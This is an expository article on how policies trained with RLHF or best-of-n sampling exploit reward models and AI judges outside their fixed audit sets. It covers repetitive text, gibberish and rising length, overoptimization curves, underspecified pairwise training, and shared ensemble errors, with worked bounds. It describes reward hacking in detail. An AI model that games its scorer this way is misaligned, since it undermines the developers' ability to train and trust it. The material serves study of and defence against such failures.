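# Reward model exploits that lie outside any fixed audit set

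## Reward models, audits and the responses an audit misses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to represent how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models on work that no program can check, such as medical advice, summaries or stories. The language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Before training, developers usually check the reward model on a fixed sample of responses, called the audit set. Training may then produce responses outside this set, such as one phrase repeated over and over, an opening line with nothing after it, an odd layout or gibberish, and some of these score very well.

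### The training loop

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it as recovering a hidden scale of quality from noisy comparisons. It begins with a language model that has learned to continue text and then to imitate good answers from people. Writing ideal answers is slow, and for tone or politeness there may be no single ideal answer, so in the next stage people only compare answers. In one of the survey's examples, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second answer, and the two answers with that label make one preference pair.

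The reward model learns from many thousands of such pairs. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one, using a formula (the Bradley–Terry loss) that depends only on the difference between the two scores.

The language model in training is the policy. For any prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that did better than the others. Left to itself this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers add a charge for distance. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is

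E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy, reference)

The first term is the average score r over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, normally the model from which training started. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the policy that maximizes this objective, which gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r/β). A high score therefore multiplies even a small probability, and by a larger factor when β is smaller.

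A policy that always gives one particular response, which the reference policy would write with probability p, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the reference policy. For a response that the reference policy writes once in a million tries, that is 13.8. If β is 0.1, the KL penalty is about 1.4 points of reward. Always writing that response then gives a higher penalized reward than keeping the reference policy if the response scores more than 1.4 points above the reference policy's average, whether or not that score is accurate.

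Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method that leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n optimizes more strongly against the scorer, much as lowering β does.

Many developers now use an AI judge in place of a reward model. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade, and its output is text. It may compare two responses and answer "A" or "B", or check a response against a list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained with such a list. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A trained reward model learns its standard from preference pairs, so changing the standard requires new data. An AI judge's standard comes mostly from its general training and its prompt, which a developer can quickly rewrite.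 Judges can also be trained on labels, so the distinction is not sharp. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two kinds of judge this way, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that first writes out its reasoning. Any of these scorers can supply the reward in the same training loop, and training can exploit the errors of any of them.

### What a static audit does

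A static audit takes a fixed set of prompts and responses, changes one feature of the responses while keeping their content the same, and records how the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness) with 100 queries for each. For a question about the benefits of exercise, a language model turned a sentence naming better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood into a numbered list of the same benefits. The model then rewrote the altered answer back again, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten and a difference in score could not come from the rewriting alone.

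The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the altered version scores higher, and the miscalibration rate is the share in which the scorer disagrees with the majority of three human raters. Scorers favoured the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Over all five features, they went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models and AI judges failed on different features. The judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The reward models were close to people on flattery but far from them on jargon and vagueness.

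The checklist in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) consists of features a script can count: characters, paragraph breaks, words shared with the query, exclamation marks and bold text. *DynaCF* (2026) strips the surface features from the preferred response in a pair and computes the change in margin, |m − m′|, where m and m′ are the preferred response's lead over the rejected one before and after the edit. If m′ drops below zero, the preference depended on surface features.

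Audits of this kind find real faults. In the code audit in *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026), a reward model scored buggy code with comments above terse correct code 98.6% of the time. A larger model from the same family penalized comments instead, so an audit result may not carry over even to a closely related model.

Auditors cannot choose responses the way training will. Lamparth and colleagues separate the audit distribution, the responses on which someone measures a scorer, from the policy-induced distribution, the responses the policy writes after training against that scorer. In a small experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, to correct a known bias towards length. Responses got shorter, as intended, so an audit that checked only length would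 have passed the fix. But the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

### Three grades of escape

How far a response falls outside an audit set determines which methods could have caught it. Three grades of distance (rare, extreme and alien) are enough to describe the evidence on this subject.

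A *rare* response is ordinary text that the reference policy could write but seldom does, so a modest sample usually misses it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which one prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The scorer mixes true quality with something irrelevant and gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common responses correctly, and an audit that drew twenty responses would miss the third one two times in three. Best-of-n sampling with n = 4 raises average true quality from 0.74 to 0.84, because the scorer mostly picks the best response. With n = 100, the 2% response nearly always appears among the candidates and is selected, and average quality drops to 0.47.

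An *extreme* response has a feature that the audit covered, but at a strength it did not test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better within the preference data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, although past some point extra length adds nothing. They report that very long answers, where short ones would have been preferable, were a real problem in their other experiments. An audit that doubled the length of its answers would detect a preference for length but would not show how the model scores answers twenty times as long.

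An *alien* response resembles neither the preference pairs nor anything the reference policy normally writes. One example is the gibberish that reward models scored above GPT-5's answers in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026).

These grades depend on the audit set, and a larger set or one with more unusual responses would shift the boundaries between them. Each grade still calls for different work. More sampling can in principle find rare responses, but it may take many draws. A 95% chance of seeing a response with probability p takes about 3/p draws, which is 150 for the toy example and three million for a one-in-a-million response. An extreme response is easy to catch once somebody thinks to push the feature further. For alien text, no amount of sampling is obviously enough, and no one has a list of features to alter.

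The KL penalty also treats the grades differently. A string of 200 tokens, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance under the reference policy, adds 921 units of KL and so loses 92 points of reward at β = 0.1, while the one-in-a-million response above loses 1.4 points. A strong penalty therefore prevents most alien text but does little about rare text. Repetitive text is an exception, because once a phrase has occurred several times in a row, a language model tends to give the next repeat a high probability, and the rest of the string adds little to the penalty.

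### Overoptimization

The toy example illustrates overoptimization, the stage of training at which the learned score still rises while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. By 2022 researchers had often seen overoptimization in language models, but measuring it would have required a vast number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to measure it without collecting that many.

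"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a GPT-3-type policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the labels came from the gold model, the team could treat its scores as the truth and attribute any shortfall to the proxy.

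In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and declined while the proxy score kept climbing. They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL between the optimized policy and the initial one, and found that two short formulas fitted:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a represents the early gain and b the later damage (b is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty). In the best-of-n formula, the peak is at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and it still held when they extended the data to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10.

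Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. A policy five times larger gained less from the optimization but peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty in the standard objective stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but did not raise the curve, although this result could depend on the experimental settings.

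Quality falls rather than just levelling off, so the proxy's error cannot be only independent, normally distributed noise added to true quality. With that kind of noise, optimization would partly select for lucky errors, but true quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues expected the other error to come mainly from the policy drifting towards responses outside the proxy's training data, where the link between the proxy and gold scores weakens. They did not test that explanation separately. Their gold model was also a network of the same family as the proxies, so any mistake they shared would have counted as quality.

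The models in that study are now several generations old, but the same pattern has appeared with AI judges. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as the gold judge. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories, and their gold judge's rating of one policy reached 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality also declines in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

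An imperfect scorer does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n selection against it does no systematic harm, however large n is. Harm depends on where the errors lie, and in particular on whether optimization can reach bad responses that the errors make look good.

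Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how much preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy. If the square-root rule holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak by only about 40%. In their theory, the KL budget, which limits how far the policy can move, should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, and a larger budget risks overoptimization. The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the rest. A response that appears in no comparison therefore has average expected quality whatever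 the labels are, and the data give no reason to choose it, but a real reward model still gives it a score.

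## What pairwise training leaves undetermined

The form of the training loss determines how much preference pairs constrain a reward model's scores, and simple algebra shows what they leave undetermined.

### Scores the loss cannot fix

Take a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

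The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that an annotator picks y_w. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 in favor of y_w gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss over all pairs, which depends only on the gaps between two responses to the same prompt.

Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x therefore leaves the loss unchanged. It also leaves the best policy for that prompt unchanged. In full, the formula described earlier for that policy gives response y the probability

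π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Adding the constant C(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Best-of-n sampling also picks the same winner with or without the constant. Some training algorithms remove the constant explicitly. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Zhang and colleagues used in their search for gibberish, subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt before each update.

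The undetermined constant in each prompt's scores makes comparisons across prompts unreliable. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 1 and 3, and two answers to another score 7 and 9. Both pairs have a gap of 2, so the loss is the same for both. But a developer who kept only responses scoring above 5 would keep both answers to the second prompt, including the worse one, and neither answer to the first. Combining several reward models causes the same problem, because each may have a different constant for the same prompt, and the median or minimum of their scores then partly reflects those constants. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero.

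The same cancellation can happen within a single prompt, where it can change the best policy. Suppose that no pair the annotators compared contains repetitive text. A scorer that could set every score separately could add 50 points to all repetitive responses without changing any score gap in the data. This constant raises only some numerators in the policy formula, so it does not cancel there, and the best policy shifts to repetitive text. The data determine the gap between two responses only if a chain of comparisons links them.

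Where comparisons exist, the loss constrains large reward gaps only weakly. Its slope with respect to a gap Δ is −σ(−Δ), with magnitude 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. Once the preferred response leads by six points, the pair hardly changes the weights. Widening the gap from 6 to 10 lowers the loss by only 0.0024, but those four points greatly affect the policy, because at β = 0.1 each point multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000.

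On ordinary pairs, disagreement among annotators limits the gap between the two responses' scores. If 5% of the labels on some type of pair go the other way, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If the labels never disagree, as one would expect when a sensible answer is compared with nonsense, the loss has no minimum, and the gap keeps growing, more and more slowly, until training stops.

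Features that never differ within a pair are a further problem. Liu and colleagues write the reward model's score as η · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers (features) that the network computes from the text and η is a list of weights. In LLaMA 7B the list has 4,096 entries. Reward training then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two feature lists in a pair. For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to weight k is

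−σ(−Δ) · (φ_k(x, y_w) − φ_k(x, y_l))

If feature k has the same value in both responses of every pair, this gradient is always zero, so gradient descent leaves weight k at its starting value. As Liu and colleagues put it, comparisons can identify only the directions of η that change a difference in reward.

Pairwise training can leave a feature's weight undetermined even when the feature is common in the data. If every French prompt came with two French answers and every English prompt with two English ones, the data would contain many examples of both languages but no information about how to score an answer in the wrong language. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would slowly pull the undetermined weight towards zero. Zero may also be wrong, because an answer in the wrong language might need a penalty and would not get one.

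### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model scores each response as w_c·c + w_k·k, where c measures content and k counts repeated fragments. In the preference data, c runs from 0 to 3 and k is always 0. Training sets w_c to 1 but leaves w_k at its starting value, which happens to be 0.3.

On the preference data, the score equals the content, so the ranking is perfect. An ordinary answer scores at most 3. A response with no content that repeats a fragment 40 times scores 0.3 × 40 = 12, and 11 repeats are enough to beat the best ordinary answer. At β = 0.1, the nine-point lead offsets a KL divergence of 90 nats. A policy that always writes the repeated text would therefore get a higher KL-penalized reward than any policy made of ordinary answers, even if the reference policy wrote that text only once in about 10^39 tries.

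If w_k had started at −0.3, the same response would have scored −12. The two scorers have the same loss and accuracy on any set of responses without repeats, however large.

Even one pair with a repeated fragment in the rejected response would help. If the two responses have equal content, the gap is −0.3, the gradient on w_k is no longer zero, and each training step lowers w_k. This is why people add deliberately mismatched or corrupted responses to the rejected side of the data. In this linear scorer, a weight learned from one repeat applies equally to forty, but a neural network can score one repeat and forty repeats quite differently.

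Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) constructed a similar case with a trained network in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. The task was to complete a Sudoku grid, and a small classifier scored each finished grid by estimating the probability that it was valid. All 400,000 grids in the classifier's training data ended in 1, and it was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids of the same kind. It accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. When they trained a generator against this classifier, the score rose above 0.8 although fewer than 10% of the generated grids were valid. The classifier learned from labels on single grids, so the problem is not limited to pairwise training.

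Pang and colleagues also found something close to the repeated-fragment case in BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. When a translation system being trained produced long outputs with that much repetition, BLEURT gave them an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for outputs with little repetition. BLEURT behaved as if w_k in the example were about zero, so its scores did not discourage repetition.

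### What fills the gap in a real network

The *support* is the range of responses that the preference data cover densely enough to constrain the scores. In the linear example, a score outside the support depends on a weight that training never changes. But most developers fine-tune the whole network, including its features, and few features are exactly equal between the two responses in every pair. Fitting the responses inside the support therefore also changes scores outside it. The resulting scores depend on the pretrained model, on which features vary together in the pairs, and on how the network extrapolates beyond its data.

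A reward model's pretrained weights already reflect a great deal of text, which often helps it score text that pairwise training leaves unconstrained. Zhang and colleagues gave a leading reward model strings of random tokens, which scored −3.4 on average, against +17.5 for GPT-5's answers. They found their high-scoring gibberish through a search. The unconstrained region is therefore not uniformly high-scoring, and most text drawn at random from it may well score badly.

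A reward model also inherits biases from its pretrained base model that preference training does not remove. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. For one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues then tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions, using word lists that psychologists had validated. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of about 0.4).

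The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words before any preference training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, using one procedure throughout but varying the source and amount of preference data, and found the difference "surprisingly durable". One-word answers are unusual in preference data, so this is a fair test of what happens where the pairs give little guidance. The difference is not evidence of an exploit, since "Love" and "Freedom" are both reasonable answers.

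*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, found a related effect on full responses. Reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and remained after separating the reward models by the preference data used in training.

Suppose the two responses in a pair always differ by the same amount in content quality as in confidence of tone. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two features' weights, so weights of 1 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 1, or 2 and −1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps them equal, and a policy can raise its score through tone alone.

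In another of their Sudoku experiments, Pang and colleagues used randomly sampled grids, and 99.9% of the invalid ones had a repeat among their last nine digits. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on held-out grids. In the first 1,500 steps of training against it, the generator mostly wrote grids without such a repeat. Of these, 92.8% were invalid, and the classifier gave the invalid ones an average score of 0.98.

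Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in simulated robots. They call it causal confusion, meaning that the learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies what people want. They labeled pairs of trajectories using each task's known true reward. They then trained a reward network on 52,326 pairs, optimized a policy against it, and compared that policy with one trained directly on the true reward.

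| Task | Held-out accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the failure came from the reward rather than the optimizer.

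For the feeding robot, let d be the distance the spoon still has to travel, negative once it has passed the mouth. The true reward falls as the absolute value of d grows. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the face from the front, where d is positive and equals its absolute value. The network learned to reward a smaller d, so the policy increased its learned reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where d is negative.

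In the reaching task, the training data contained a slight correlation between high speed and high reward. The resulting policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly scored a folded-arm trajectory below a successful reach, but it scored the spinning version far above both.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped the reaching robot a lot. It did not fix the feeding robot, because the network was using a relevant input, distance to the mouth, in the wrong form. For the scratching task, more data and a larger network were not enough. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

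In another experiment, researchers added noise to the preference labels. Rewards learned from the noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean ones on states from the preference data, but further from it on the states that the policies visited. An audit on the preference data would have favoured the rewards that were less accurate on those visited states.

These networks were small, with two hidden layers and no pretraining, and their inputs were positions and speeds. A language model has far more prior knowledge to help it choose between two explanations that fit equally well. That probably makes crude errors like the signed distance rarer, although Christian and colleagues' result suggests that this knowledge has its own biases.

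*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as a network's average loss outside the support of its training data. For a reward model, this corresponds to the gap between its score and true quality on responses outside the support. Xu and colleagues trained plain feedforward networks with ReLU units (which output positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise) on curves such as a quadratic or a cosine. The networks followed the curve inside the range of the data, but outside it their predictions became straight lines almost at once. A linear fit along directions from the origin always had an R² above 0.99. They also proved that, for two-layer networks, the slope in any direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t from the origin.

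Straight-line continuation of this kind would produce the ever-rising score for length that Gao and colleagues had worried about.

Xu and colleagues also proved that if the true function is linear, the network learns it everywhere, provided that the training data cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in the training data, the extrapolation error was much larger, even for a linear function. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so that some combinations of features are missing. The repeat count in the two-feature example is such an input because it is 0 in all the data.

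The proofs assume extremely wide networks, a squared loss and numerical inputs. Reward models are transformers with a pairwise loss, and most transformers rescale their final features before the last layer, which limits the score. That limit can still be high. The highest-scoring gibberish Zhang and colleagues found averaged +43.8, two and a half times the average for GPT-5's answers. The theory explains why a trend might continue past the data, but it cannot predict which trend will continue or how far in any particular reward model.

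### Models that agree on the test set and differ elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from structural failure, where the data favour a wrong rule, as when a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in that dataset, so a model had to use them to do as well as possible on it.

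Researchers can distinguish underspecification from structural failure by training the same pipeline several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and testing the resulting models on inputs designed to differ from the training data. Structural failure should make all the models fail in the same way, whereas underspecification makes their results differ on these inputs even though they perform similarly on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

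For reward models, the difference matters because it determines whether a second scorer can reveal the error. The stray weight of 0.3 is a clear case of underspecification. Another training run might start that weight at −0.3, and the two scorers would then disagree strongly about repeated text. The feeding robot is harder to classify. The data allowed the right rule, but if networks tend to learn the same convenient wrong one, several of them may agree on it. Straight-line extrapolation could also lead scorers to share an error, because separately trained networks that fit the same rising trend will tend to continue it in the same direction.

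To test reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with five runs per size. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

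On held-out data the 25 models were nearly interchangeable. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% for conversation, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The differences appeared under optimization. In best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, the reward model used for selection gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining seed gave the same summaries 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35. A single unselected summary averaged 0.67, so selection raised scores under all the models, but by different amounts.

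The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. The model that picked a summary scored it 0.53 points higher than models from other pretraining runs did, and models with the same pretraining seed would have revealed only 0.25 points of that gap. Given 64 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds picked the same one only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models that shared a pretraining seed. Models also agreed less on how to rank responses as reinforcement learning progressed, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

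One response to such disagreement is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five, using a larger T5 reward model to judge how often the optimized output beat the original policy's. In best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, outputs chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning, ensembles also reduced how often the larger model's score fell while the training score rose. These results may be too optimistic because the larger model had learned from the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 as a separate judge showed more overoptimization.

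The ensembles failed where their members shared an error. In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post, although the preference data only slightly favored length or copying. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Averaging the members' scores could not help, because every member scored responses with these features highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same way.

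Suppose each scorer's output is true quality plus an error shared by all scorers and an independent error of its own. Averaging five scorers divides the variance of the independent errors by five but does not reduce the shared error. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement does not help either, since the shared error creates no disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and distinguishes two kinds of shared error. An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt does not affect the choice among them, as explained at the start of this section, but one that varies with the response remains exploitable after averaging.

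The T5 models are small and old by current standards, and repeating the experiment with today's models would require several full pretraining runs. More recent work varies parts that take less compute to train. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze one pretrained model, Gemma-2B-IT, and trained ten scoring heads on top with the same preference data. This is close to the linear case, because all ten heads use the same features. On test items from the first RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for one response averaged above 4, and the heads differed by more than a constant shift. Identical features and data therefore do not determine the score, even for ordinary responses. How much a variance of 4 matters depends on the usual score gap between a good and a bad response.

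*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested whether disagreement among preference models points to mistakes. It used five models that each take two responses and return the probability that the first is better. Each was trained on a separate part of the data, and a known scorer supplied the correct labels. On 37,614 comparisons from unseen prompts, the variance among the five models' predictions separated the ensemble's mistakes from its correct judgments with an AUROC of 0.67. This means a randomly chosen mistake had a 67% chance of showing more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct judgment, compared with 50% for guessing.

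## What accuracy on sampled responses can and cannot guarantee

A developer usually has one reward model and one measure of its quality, such as its average error on an audit sample or the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. How well that measure predicts the reward model's accuracy during a training run depends on how much training changes the frequency of each response.

### Bounding the policy's error

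Fix a prompt. Let D(y) be the probability that the audit draws response y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy writes it. Let e(y) be the scoring error, meaning the absolute gap between the scorer's output and true quality, after someone has chosen the prompt's arbitrary constant so that both are on one scale. Then

E_π[e] = Σ π(y) · e(y) = Σ [π(y)/D(y)] · D(y) · e(y)

≤ M · Σ D(y) · e(y) = M · E_D[e]

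Here M is the largest value of π(y)/D(y) over all responses. The first line multiplies and divides each term by D(y), and the second replaces every ratio with the largest one. If the mean error on the audit distribution D is 0.05 and no response is more than 20 times as likely under the policy as under D, the policy's mean error is at most 1.

Best-of-n sampling satisfies the condition. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) gives the probability of each response y under best-of-n as F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that one draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. When no two responses tie, F − G is the reference probability of y, and F^n − G^n is at most n(F − G). So if the audit also samples from the reference policy, M is at most n, and best-of-20 can multiply the mean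 error by at most 20.

M is infinite when the policy can write something that the audit could never draw. An audit made of human-written answers, or of answers edited to fit a template, leaves out much of what a language model can produce. Sampling from the reference policy keeps M finite, because a language model gives every possible next token nonzero probability, but M can still be very large. A policy that always writes y has a ratio of 1/D(y), which is 10^400 for the 200-token string described earlier.

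The scoring error also limits how much quality training can lose. Suppose policy π̂ has the highest learned score and policy π* has the highest true quality. The true quality of π* exceeds its learned score by at most E_π*[e]. That score is no higher than the learned score of π̂, which exceeds the true quality of π̂ by at most E_π̂[e]. The loss of quality, or regret, is therefore at most E_π*[e] + E_π̂[e]. For this bound to be small, the scorer has to be accurate both on the best responses and on the responses training chooses, and nobody knows the second group at the time of the audit.

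More preference data from the reference policy does not remove the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that when a network has limited capacity, the best fit to the reference policy's responses is generally not the best fit to a later policy's. Even with unlimited data, standard training converges to the best fit for the reference policy. Their method reweights the preference pairs to match the later policy, and its error bound contains the largest weight as a factor. A pair's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its two responses, so the largest weight grows quickly as the later policy moves away from the reference policy. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes about four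 times as much data.

### A flaw with probability one in a million

Suppose each response from the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to a flawed set, and the scorer overrates every response in that set by 40 points. The audit samples 10,000 responses from the reference policy.

The flawed set adds 40 × 0.000001, or 0.00004, to the audit's true mean error. If ordinary scoring errors vary by about half a point, the average over 10,000 responses is uncertain by about 0.005, more than a hundred times the added error, so an audit of that size would not reliably detect the flaw. Ranking accuracy would change even less, since only about two random pairs in a million contain a flawed response.

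If flawed responses have a total probability of 0.000001, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none, since the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If the sample contained none, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that their total probability is below about 0.0003, which is 300 times the actual value.

A policy that always answers from the set has a mean error of 40. This equals the bound, since M is a million and a million times 0.00004 is 40, so the inequality cannot be tightened without further assumptions. If only 1% of the policy's answers come from the set, its mean error is 0.4, which is still 10,000 times the set's contribution to the audit.

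Training also draws more responses than most audits do. A run that samples 1,000 responses at each of 1,000 steps draws a million, and has a 63% chance of drawing at least one from the flawed set even if the policy never changes. Once a flawed response appears, its 40-point advantage makes the update raise the probability of that response and similar ones.

With the same figures, a clean audit does give a guarantee if the error is capped. Suppose the developer knows that no response can be overrated by more than 40 points, for instance because the training code caps the score. A set of responses with probability 0.0003 could then contribute at most 0.012 points of undetected mean error. If the developer can tolerate one extra point of error, the policy is safe as long as M stays below 1/0.012, or about 83. So 10,000 clean samples justify roughly best-of-80 sampling against this scorer, at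 95% confidence, and ten times as many samples would justify a tenfold larger M. Without a cap on the error, no finite sample gives such a guarantee, since a rare enough response could be overrated by any amount.

### When a small average error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that, for a given data distribution that covers everything, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. It also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a scorer meets that level and still leads to a policy with high regret, which the paper calls an error-regret mismatch. The results do not conflict, because the error required in the first depends on the data distribution. The paper's setting includes tasks with many steps, but the reasoning is short for a single response to a prompt.

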